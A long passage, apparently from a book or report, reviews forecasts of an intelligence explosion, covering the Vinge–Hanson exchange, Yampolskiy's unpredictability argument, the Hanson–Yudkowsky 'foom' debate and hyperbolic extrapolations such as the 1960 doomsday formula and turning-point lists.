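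These predictions are not equally useful. The expanding sphere concerns the very long run and does not cover what would happen to people in the first year. The economic prediction holds only if there are several competing agents, and Bostrom suspected there might be only one. The prediction from values assumes that the builders give the system the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake, and much of his 2014 book is about how hard such a mistake would be to avoid. Even a forecaster who knew the values might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them. The examples refute the claim that nothing can be predicted, but a government could not base many plans on them.

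Bostrom also objected that if the aftermath were completely unpredictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell what any action would lead to. He later made a similar point about planning in general in *The Future of Humanity*: learning from experience helps only if the lessons of the past will apply to the future. This is a good reason not to assume unpredictability without strong evidence, but it is not evidence that the future is predictable.

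### Goldfish, butterflies and people

Vinge compared people's understanding of superhuman minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale on which each understands only those near or below it. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general language, logic and a theory of computation, and can use them to describe minds more capable than their own. He wrote that even a very stupid computer program can deal with almost anything that someone explains to it in enough detail. Groups of people also understand and manage systems that no single member could.

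Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had already argued that a superintelligence as incomprehensible to people as people are to ants would imply a terrible failing in the sciences of mind. He thought the future becomes gradually harder to foresee the further ahead one looks, as it always has, rather than disappearing behind the "opaque wall" that Vinge had described.

His argument about understanding in outline is convincing, but it mostly ignores time. A person could follow a chess computer's search at one position per second, but a billion positions would take about 32 years. That pace may be good enough for a historian, whereas a forecaster has to understand the system before it acts. A large group could divide the work, but more copies of the system could also run.

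The programmer Hal Finney suggested in the email discussion that prediction might not need much understanding. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, without knowing why some people collect butterflies. Its crude model is still right about the danger, which is what matters to it. People might likewise predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that affect them most. However, natural selection shaped the butterfly's instincts over a very long time, during which a great many butterflies died. People would have had no comparable experience with superhuman minds.

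### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for some more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible.

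Vinge had also come to take more seriously a less mysterious picture of superhuman minds. The self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's, but it could draw on an enormous amount of unconscious processing. From outside, it would look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Such a mind would be easier to imagine, but its decisions might be no easier to predict, because the reasons for them would lie in the unconscious part. Vinge also accepted that people should think about what superhumans would be like. He wrote that this was a matter of life and death if the take-off was slow enough for anyone to respond.

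Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong claim, and his views on speed did not change. On 15 September 1998 he ranked a very hard take-off as the most likely outcome. He ranked second a future with no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) still described what comes after the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Five years later he said that people had learned no more about the world after the singularity, though he thought they might have learned more about the run-up.

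Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that a billion years of technology could produce a world they cannot imagine. Vinge seemed to expect such a world within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he thought was only decades away. Hanson took Vinge's evolutionary analogy to mean that progress speeds up with the processors doing the thinking. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still have been too weak, compared with all the human brains in the world, to make a visible difference. That is possible, but it means that a lack of acceleration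 cannot count against the theory until machines do most of the thinking.

By 16 September Hanson was complaining, in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that he would not defend his opinions about dates and speed. The complaint was largely fair. Nobody can measure how understandable a kind of progress is, so it is hard to say what would refute the mild claim.

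The claim does identify one way in which later technology could differ from past advances. Unpredictability is not new, since people in 1800 failed to foresee industrial society, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can ever predict the growth of knowledge. But an engineer in 1800 could take a steam engine apart and see how it worked. If machines design later technology, people may be unable to understand the designs even when they can examine them. This is a much weaker claim than saying that nothing beyond that point can be foreseen.

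### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later tried to prove something close to the strong claim. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a more intelligent system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
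2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

This is partly right, as chess shows. Someone who could predict every move of the best chess program could play those moves and so play as well as the program. A much weaker player therefore cannot predict every move.

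But the proof leaves out time and tools. A person with pencil, paper and enough centuries could carry out a program's instructions by hand and arrive at every one of its decisions, without being as intelligent as the program in any useful sense. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a person could also run a copy on a faster computer and read its decisions in advance. The proof therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that an unaided person cannot reliably predict, in time, everything a more capable system will do on hard problems, and this is close to what "more capable" means.

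Yampolskiy accepts that the narrower conclusion still allows results to be predicted. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which move it would make each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. As the gap in ability widens, the moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier to predict. On the chess rating scale, a player 800 points ahead is favoured to win by 100 to 1, so the weaker player can be nearly certain of losing while having little idea how the game will go.

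Yampolskiy cites a similar result from physics. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes can be predicted at a coarse level even though nobody can predict them in detail without running them step by step. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion are coarse in this way, since they concern dates, growth rates and broad effects. Most of them also concern the period before any system is superhuman, to which the proof does not apply.

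Predicting the result is harder outside chess. Chess players know the rules and what counts as winning, but people may have only a vague idea of an AI system's goal. Yampolskiy points out that even a known goal can be reached in endlessly many ways, most of them undesirable and unsafe. Someone could correctly predict that a system will cure a disease without knowing what else it will do in the process.

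Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. This does not follow from his proof, because people can sometimes guarantee a property of all of a system's actions without predicting any of them. If the software that runs a chess match rejects illegal moves, no illegal move will appear on the board, however brilliant the player. He also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will show a particular behaviour. Engineers can still prove such things about programs they have designed for that purpose. It is much harder to see how anyone would do this for a system that acts freely in the world, so he may be right about the difficulty even though his proof does not establish it.

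### Vinge's warning signs

In his 1998 replies, Vinge named three developments that would suggest the singularity was on its way. He later wrote that a hard take-off, the kind he thought most likely, might last less than 100 hours and come "without obvious precursors". The three signs would therefore be most useful if a hard take-off did not happen.

One sign of a coming singularity was software that resembles living things. Vinge would bet on failure if programmers kept writing deterministic programs, but he thought the singularity was probably coming if they began to get results from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic, biological methods. In that case, the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms within ten or fifteen years. He thought people would accept some unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they had with working dogs.

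The leading AI systems of 2026 fit this description well, though they came later than he expected. Developers train large neural networks instead of writing rules for them, and the same request can produce different answers. METR finds its time horizons by observing how often a model succeeds, which is more like testing an animal than checking a calculation. Conventional software is still in use, however, and people or other programs can read and test the code that Claude contributes to Anthropic's codebase.

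Vinge worried about an alternative he jokingly called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule that software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount. This is very close to the pattern that Thorstad found in chess, Go and weather prediction. The methods that Vinge took as a sign of the singularity have therefore appeared alongside the diminishing returns that he took as a sign of failure. His 1993 essay included another sign of failure, a levelling off of hardware performance in the early 2000s because people could not automate enough of the design work. Chips kept improving well beyond that date.

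Another sign was that the most effective research organisations would no longer have crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. This was partly true by 2026. AI agents were already doing a good deal of the research work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but people often had to step in on longer tasks. Such an organisation has plenty of labour for well-defined tasks but can still be short of people who know which tasks are worth doing.

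The last sign was true, persistent technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving from one sector to another. It had not clearly appeared by late 2026, when unemployment in the United States was about 4%. Hiring for office jobs had been weak, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other causes, and only several years of data could show that the losses were permanent. Low unemployment is weak evidence against an approaching explosion, because AI companies could automate their own research, which employs relatively few people, long before AI replaced most workers elsewhere.

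## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on sudden take-off

In late 2008, ten years after questioning Vinge about how fast take-off would be, Robin Hanson debated the question at far greater length with Eliezer Yudkowsky in essays on the blog Overcoming Bias. The two also debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is a nickname for an AI's rapid rise, within weeks or hours, to abilities far beyond those of anything else.

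Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about whether a single program would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, and to keep the best versions to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about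 which tools would matter, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users, so a few key insights are not enough.

Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He argued that a computer mouse helps an engineer but leaves the engineer's brain as it was, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code changes the system that makes the improvements. The only past event he would compare with that was the origin of life.

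### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking ability to improve itself. He introduced it with a nuclear reactor, but stressed that he was not arguing by analogy. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is below 1.

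The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*.

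For an AI, rewriting its own software or renting more computers would be a quick round, and building a chip factory would be a slow one. If *k* is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth gradually. Yudkowsky expected *k* to be well above 1 and the rounds to be quick. He gave no date because nobody can calculate when *k* will pass 1 for AI, whereas Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate which layer of uranium would make his reactor self-sustaining. Yudkowsky thought the climb to superintelligence might take anything from seconds to years.

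Yudkowsky's main evidence was the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection worked on our ancestors by the same blind method throughout, and it does not seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement. Selection is also inefficient. A mutation that gives its bearers a 3% advantage has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and takes about 768 generations to spread through 100,000 individuals. If later improvements to the brain had brought much smaller benefits, most would never have spread.

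The size of the human brain supports the same conclusion. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so tissue that adds little is a burden. If better wiring had let our ancestors do the same thinking with fewer cells, and extra thinking had been of little use, their brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable.

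Natural selection improved brains from outside, with roughly constant pressure, whereas an AI that improved itself would get better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that progress should accelerate if the difficulty of each improvement rises no faster than it did for our ancestors.

This is good evidence that intelligence did not require exponentially growing effort up to the human level, but weaker evidence about what happens above that level, which no species has reached. Yudkowsky answers that there is no known reason for the difficulty to jump at that point. He also concedes that selection for intelligence probably intensified as people competed more with their brains, which would hide some diminishing returns. Hanson attributed much of human success to culture, the knowledge people have accumulated and passed on since they acquired language. If he is right, part of the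 gap between people and chimpanzees came from a step that can happen only once, and AI systems that learn from human writing have already taken it.

### How a week's lead becomes a monopoly

Fast self-improvement does not by itself mean that one project wins. Yudkowsky asked why the most advanced country does not keep pulling further ahead if knowledge helps produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily copy what others had worked out. Our ancestors did pull away from the other apes, because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees.

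Yudkowsky expected AI projects to be more like species than like countries. Their designs would differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless to another, and the leaders would keep their best methods secret. Above all, he expected the returns to be so large that even a short lead would be decisive. Suppose two projects follow the same path a week apart. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1% ahead. If ability doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable, and may be able to stop the other project from catching up.

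Hanson had listed conditions that make one competitor's victory more or less complete. A runaway winner is more likely when competitors have very different resources and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Leaks, shared standards and suppliers who profit from the winner's success make that outcome less likely. He thought new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms and then converge on a standard, after which improvements spread easily. By 2013, Yudkowsky had partly conceded this point. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and he no longer thought Hanson's scenario "completely unthinkable".

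### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his own forecast on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), he fitted exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found long periods of fairly steady growth separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. Other researchers have fitted single accelerating curves to similar data. The table shows Hanson's preferred fit and includes the growth of animal brains as a rough comparison from before there was an economy.

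| What grew | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the three factors in the table gives an economic doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

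Hanson used simpler figures in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. There the economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 60-fold. From these speed-ups he concluded that the economy would soon take between a week and a month to double. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His range fits only if the industrial economy doubles about every six years, as in the older model.

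The date of the next transition is much vaguer. It was already overdue in 2008 if each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, but it comes around 2075 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did.

Hanson therefore predicted a sudden change too. Each past transition took less time than the old economy needed to double, so the next one should take only a few years. If it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would start to double annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from the trend, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. In the equation from his 1998 paper, output grows by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which makes it a fast take-off by Christiano's test.

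Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about who would take off. Most inventions improve one small part of the economy, and even a revolution in manufacturing would leave the rest much as it was. But wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace workers would affect almost everything. Hanson compared the tasks that people do to a landscape and the abilities of machines to a rising sea. The sea has risen slowly for centuries, but if many jobs lie on a broad plateau, a small further rise will flood them all at once.

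Hanson expected the take-off to come from whole brain emulations, which are detailed software copies of particular human brains. An emulation would be about as good as a person at most tasks, and its owner could copy a trained worker as easily as a program. Thousands of firms would buy, sell and improve these workers, and the economy would take off as a whole.

### How much the growth record can bear

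These figures rest on little data. Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 1.25 million years later. The doubling time for hunting depends heavily on them. In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had fitted equations to such data warned that it was too poor for advanced mathematics to be clearly more informative than verbal debate.

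Hanson tested his curves by fitting them only to data from before 1900. One version then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it dated the industrial transition about forty years too late. He concluded that his method was better at predicting growth rates than dates. But this tests whether the curves can fit a growth mode that has already begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

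A harder test is to imagine using his method in 1700, when there had been only one transition between economies. Someone who expected another 250-fold speed-up would have predicted a doubling time of under four years, but the actual figure was about 15. That error is large, but far smaller than that of anyone who expected output to keep doubling every 900 years.

The preferred model has done badly since. It puts the halfway point of the industrial transition in 2020, when its equation gives growth of 5–6% a year and rising, well above the actual 3%. The projected two-week doubling time is based on the same 6.3-year figure, so it should probably be several times longer. Hanson has also loosened his forecast. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected a transition in the next few centuries that would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double "every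 few months or faster".

### Inside and outside views

A disagreement about how to forecast underlay the two forecasts. An outside view predicts a case from the record of similar cases, and an inside view reasons from the details of the case itself. Psychologists have found that people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished it last year. Imagining the task in detail makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate. Hanson thought that people who wrote about the singularity were making the same mistake on a larger scale.

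Yudkowsky accepted the finding for tasks that resemble earlier ones. For a Moon rocket, whose parts all obey known laws, engineers can do better by calculating the path. He thought neither method would work well for something really new, and that the best anyone could do was a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes but drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided. For example, he would say that engineers who thought a million times faster would improve computer chips more quickly, but not by how much.

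Yudkowsky's main objection to Hanson drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the known trade-off between inflation and unemployment held only while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped, employers and workers changed their expectations and the old relationship broke down. Yudkowsky thought that growth rates were similar, because they reflect what human brains have achieved and may no longer be a reliable basis for prediction once something else does the thinking.

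Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who took an outside view chose different past cases. Hanson chose economic transitions, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and another writer chose prophecies of a new world, which have so far always failed. Yudkowsky knew of no way to settle such a dispute, whereas people who disagree about causes can at least look for evidence about them. He found it absurd that Hanson's projection would be the same whether the next great invention was a superintelligent AI or a drug that added five IQ points. Hanson replied that his estimate covered all the possible inventions because he did not know which would come next. He put the chance that the old pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

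Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that anyone can invent a theory that fits the past. He wanted people to try out new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, and he preferred concepts that economists had already used for decades. He then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky distinguishes ordinary improvements from rarer ones that change the process of improvement, such as sex in evolution or science in human history (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Hanson took this to mean that human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. But all three speed-ups were similar in size, and he thought it more likely that farming had led to writing than the reverse.

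Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates, and that population size is a poor measure of progress. If wolves become 20% better at hunting but need 10% more energy, the same prey may support fewer wolves. Hanson then asked why such a change should speed things up in future if it had no clear connection with past speed-ups.

That question exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's argument. His answer means that the historical record cannot count against his theory, but then it cannot support the theory either. Hanson's method has a similar weakness. He grouped farming, industry and AI together because all three might raise the growth rate, which already assumes that their similarities matter more than their differences. Economists had tested his concepts, but only on economies run by people. Yudkowsky eventually proposed that both sides write down their assumptions as equations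 and discard any that contradict history.

### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 LessWrong post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that could be checked by then. Hanson came out slightly ahead, though several commenters disputed the verdicts. The post also describes how painful it was to find clear predictions in 700 pages of debate.

Yudkowsky was right about what kind of machine would come first. Hanson had thought emulations were slightly more likely to arrive before other forms of AI, but they are still far off. Hanson had also admired Cyc, a project to type millions of common-sense facts into a database by hand, while Yudkowsky had called most of it bogus. Language models now do almost everything Cyc was supposed to do, without its database. Hanson's economic argument still holds up fairly well despite this mistake, because a company can copy a trained AI model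 as easily as an emulation.

Hanson was right about hardware. Yudkowsky estimated in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind as intelligent as a person, if someone found the right program. But according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computing power used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the progress depended on it. Yudkowsky later blamed this dependence on researchers' limitations rather than the nature of the problem. He could be right, but as long as a leading model needs a data centre and months of training, each round of self-improvement is slow and an intelligence explosion in somebody's basement is unlikely.

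The evidence on sharing mostly favours Hanson. Almost all leading systems are now transformers, a type of neural network, so a good idea at one company usually works at another. Commenters on the post pointed out that what a model has learned is harder to transfer. Engineers can merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but generally only if both began as copies of the same model. Training one model on another's answers is easier. Yudkowsky was right that the leading companies would become secretive, since they no longer publish how they train their best models.

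Secrecy has not given anyone a long lead. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, in September 2024 but did not explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in mathematics and programming, and published its method. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still close in capability, and the best downloadable models were some months behind.

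But a lead of a few months now produces a larger gap in capability than it used to. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, the models of a company three months ahead could complete tasks about a third longer than its rival's could. Now that the time horizon doubles about every three months, the same lead lets them complete tasks twice as long. Yudkowsky described this mechanism, although he expected doubling times far shorter than three months.

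The debaters also disagreed about what AI would do before it reached the human level. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving system would either stall without outside help or break through into an explosion, and that the range in between might be narrow. By 2026 AI systems had spent many months in that range, doing much of the work at AI companies but still relying on people for direction. Companies were selling them to very many customers. This looks more like the gradual rise Hanson described than like a program that stays useless until just before it takes over the world.

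World output shows no sign yet of leaving its old trend, but neither Yudkowsky's theory nor Hanson's requires it to have done so by now. Yudkowsky expected an explosion to begin inside one project, where economic statistics would not show it. Hanson expected no more than a few years between the first visible change in growth and an economy that doubles every year.

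## Dates read from long historical curves

Hanson divided economic history into separate periods of exponential growth. Other researchers have fitted a single accelerating curve to the whole record. If that curve is a hyperbola, it reaches infinity at a definite date. The most famous such date, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted this formula to them:

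*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The formula typically differs from the estimates by about 7%. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until the final date halves.

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, so the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they can communicate, which lets a larger population cooperate better against nature and grow at a higher percentage rate. If that rate is proportional to the population, the number of people added each year is proportional to the population squared, and the population follows a hyperbola.

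The table compares the formula with the actual population. The last column shows the growth rate that the formula implies for that year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8% |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.3% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |

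The formula seemed to work for decades. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) points out that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still slightly larger than the formula predicted. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and the formula requires a rate above 2.1% in every year after 1980. The population stayed above the curve for so long only because it had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have noticed the failure about 25 years after growth began to slow.

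In November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The formula gives about 60 trillion people for the day before doomsday, or one for every two square metres of land. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports that the United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

The date was partly a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years, too wide to single out a day. Science News nevertheless ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). The article said only that the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and it urged people to prevent this by having just over two children per family. Women now have about 2.2 children on average, mostly without the laws and tax penalties that the article discussed.

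The paper was serious about the trend, though. It predicted "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so that people would not starve but be "squeezed to death". It also presented the forecast as fairly safe, because it extended a record of nearly two thousand years by only 4%. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

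Calendar time is a misleading measure here because, in the formula, the population doubles fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and then infinitely many times in the next 69 years. The formula also fails in the distant past, since it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained more fully why population growth had accelerated. A new idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it, and a population twice as large should contain twice as many people clever or lucky enough to have one. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the population. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people rather than richer ones. Together, these two assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional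 to its size, as in the doomsday formula.

Kremer applied the model to population estimates that went back a million years. He also tested it without relying on those estimates. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By about 1500 the Old World had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order because the larger regions began with more people. But five cases are few, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

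The second assumption stopped holding when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Economic growth no longer produced a proportionate increase in people, and therefore in inventors. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes this as the cancellation of a mathematical singularity that had been on course until then. He suggests that AI could restore the old feedback, because a company that earned more could run more AI researchers, whether or not people had more children.

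This would explain why the forecast failed and how something like it could still come true. But it gives no date, because the population record shows how quickly growth accelerated while the feedback worked and contains no information about when machines will be able to replace inventors.

### Turning points that crowd together

A second group of forecasts uses the timing of important events instead of population. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 turning points from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. On his list, the Middle Ages begin around 515, the modern period around 1500, the age of steam and electricity around 1835, the information revolution in 1950 and the global spread of information in 1991. The intervals between these dates are about 985, 335, 115 and 41 years, so each is roughly a third as long as the one before.

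If intervals keep shrinking by a constant factor, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, as in Chalmers's example of machines that each run twice as fast as their builders. Panov found an average factor of 2.67 over his whole list. After an interval of 41 years, the next ones would last about 15, 6 and 2 years, and so on, adding up to about 25 years. Counting from 1991, this gives a limit in 2016. Panov fitted the whole list at once and got 2004.

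The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled a similar list in Geneva at almost the same time. He collected 302 events from about fifteen timelines, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and grouped them into 28 clusters that run from the Big Bang to the internet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 27 of the clusters for a graph in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted hyperbolas to both lists. For each event he divided 1 by the number of years until the next event, which gives a rate of turning points per year, *y*. His best fits were:

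- Modis and Kurzweil's list: *y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*)
- Panov's list: *y* = 1.886/(2027 − *t*)^1.01

According to the first formula, turning points came about once a century at 200 years before 2029, once every thousand years at 2,000 years before, and once every billion years at two billion years before. Each formula accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the rates.

Korotayev had doubted both lists and still has many complaints about their events and dates. He changed his mind about the pattern because Panov and Modis worked independently from entirely different sources, and because their limit dates almost coincide with the limit date for population. The two lists have very little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet they produce nearly the same curve.

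### How much of the pattern comes from the method

That agreement can also count against the pattern. If lists of very different events give the same curve, the curve may depend more on how people make the lists than on what happened.

Suppose someone chose events almost at random, with each falling between a fifth and four fifths of the way from the previous event to 2029. The rate at each event would then lie between 1.25 and 5 divided by the number of years left. A fitted hyperbola would have an exponent close to 1 and a numerator close to 2, as both of Korotayev's do. It would also account for more than 99% of the variation, because the rates differ by a factor of over a hundred million between the first events and the last, but by at most a factor of four for any given number of years left. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, likewise warns that a high correlation does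 not prove a good fit.

People may well choose events this way because they remember recent history in more detail. An acquaintance told Modis he should have included Facebook, which she thought was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. Modis admits that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern in his list. He also discloses that he supplied the dates for one of his timelines, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a biology professor wrote one as a class assignment.

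In a later chapter, Korotayev considered whether biased perception produces the pattern. He concluded that such bias can produce a hyperbolic series, but that real acceleration explains most of this one. The population record partly supports him, because it does not depend on anyone's choice of events and clearly shows growth speeding up over thousands of years. However, it cannot be used to check the first four billion years the lists cover, when there were no people.

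The limit dates are weaker evidence than the acceleration. Moving a limit date by a few years barely changes its distance from events millions of years ago, so the date depends almost entirely on the last few entries in the list. Panov's and Modis's lists are similar there, since both have a turning point in 1950 and the last one comes in 1991 on Panov's list and about 1995 on Modis's. Korotayev himself attributes much of the agreement between the dates to coincidence.

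Other calculations have given different dates. According to Korotayev, in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated two limits for human history, 1921 and 2025. The Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko got 1981. Modis, using the list from which Korotayev later derived 2029, found that constant acceleration would lead to infinite change around 2022.

### Acceleration without end, or a turning point

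Kurzweil expects technological progress to keep accelerating. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity, by which he means a profound transformation of human life, in 2045. He knows that individual technologies follow S-curves, but thinks a new technology will take over each time an old one levels off. He calls the overall pattern exponential, but as Korotayev points out, the curve in his own graph is a hyperbola. Kurzweil's written descriptions also describe hyperbolic growth. Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes him to mean that the rate of progress would double in the 14 years after 2000, then in 7, and so on. These periods add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028, 17 years before Kurzweil's singularity.

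His dates for AI come from the growth of computing power rather than from this curve, so they do not depend on the list of turning points. His date of 2029 is still possible. His detailed forecasts have a mixed record. In 2020 an online community checked 105 predictions he made in 1999 for the following twenty years and found 24% of them accurate and 67% false, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*. Many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, which suggests that he was often right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed.

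Korotayev draws the opposite conclusion from the hyperbola. He thinks the limit date marks roughly when acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. His main evidence is that world population followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s, about fifty years before the limit date, and then departed from it. He also cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that, during human history, the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from one turning point to the next, while the intervals between turning points shrank by about the same factor. If turning points came faster because there were more people to bring them about, they should stop accelerating when population growth slows.

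He even reads the 1960 article as a forecast that the old pattern was about to end. This reading is generous, since the article projected that the trend would continue unless people deliberately stopped it.

Korotayev's argument is better than extending the curve, because it explains why the curve would bend. But the explanation applies only while people do the inventing. If AI systems can do it, slower population growth need not slow new turning points, and Alexander's cancelled singularity could resume. The lists cannot show whether Kurzweil or Korotayev is right, because they end before 2000 and both men are predicting what happens afterwards.

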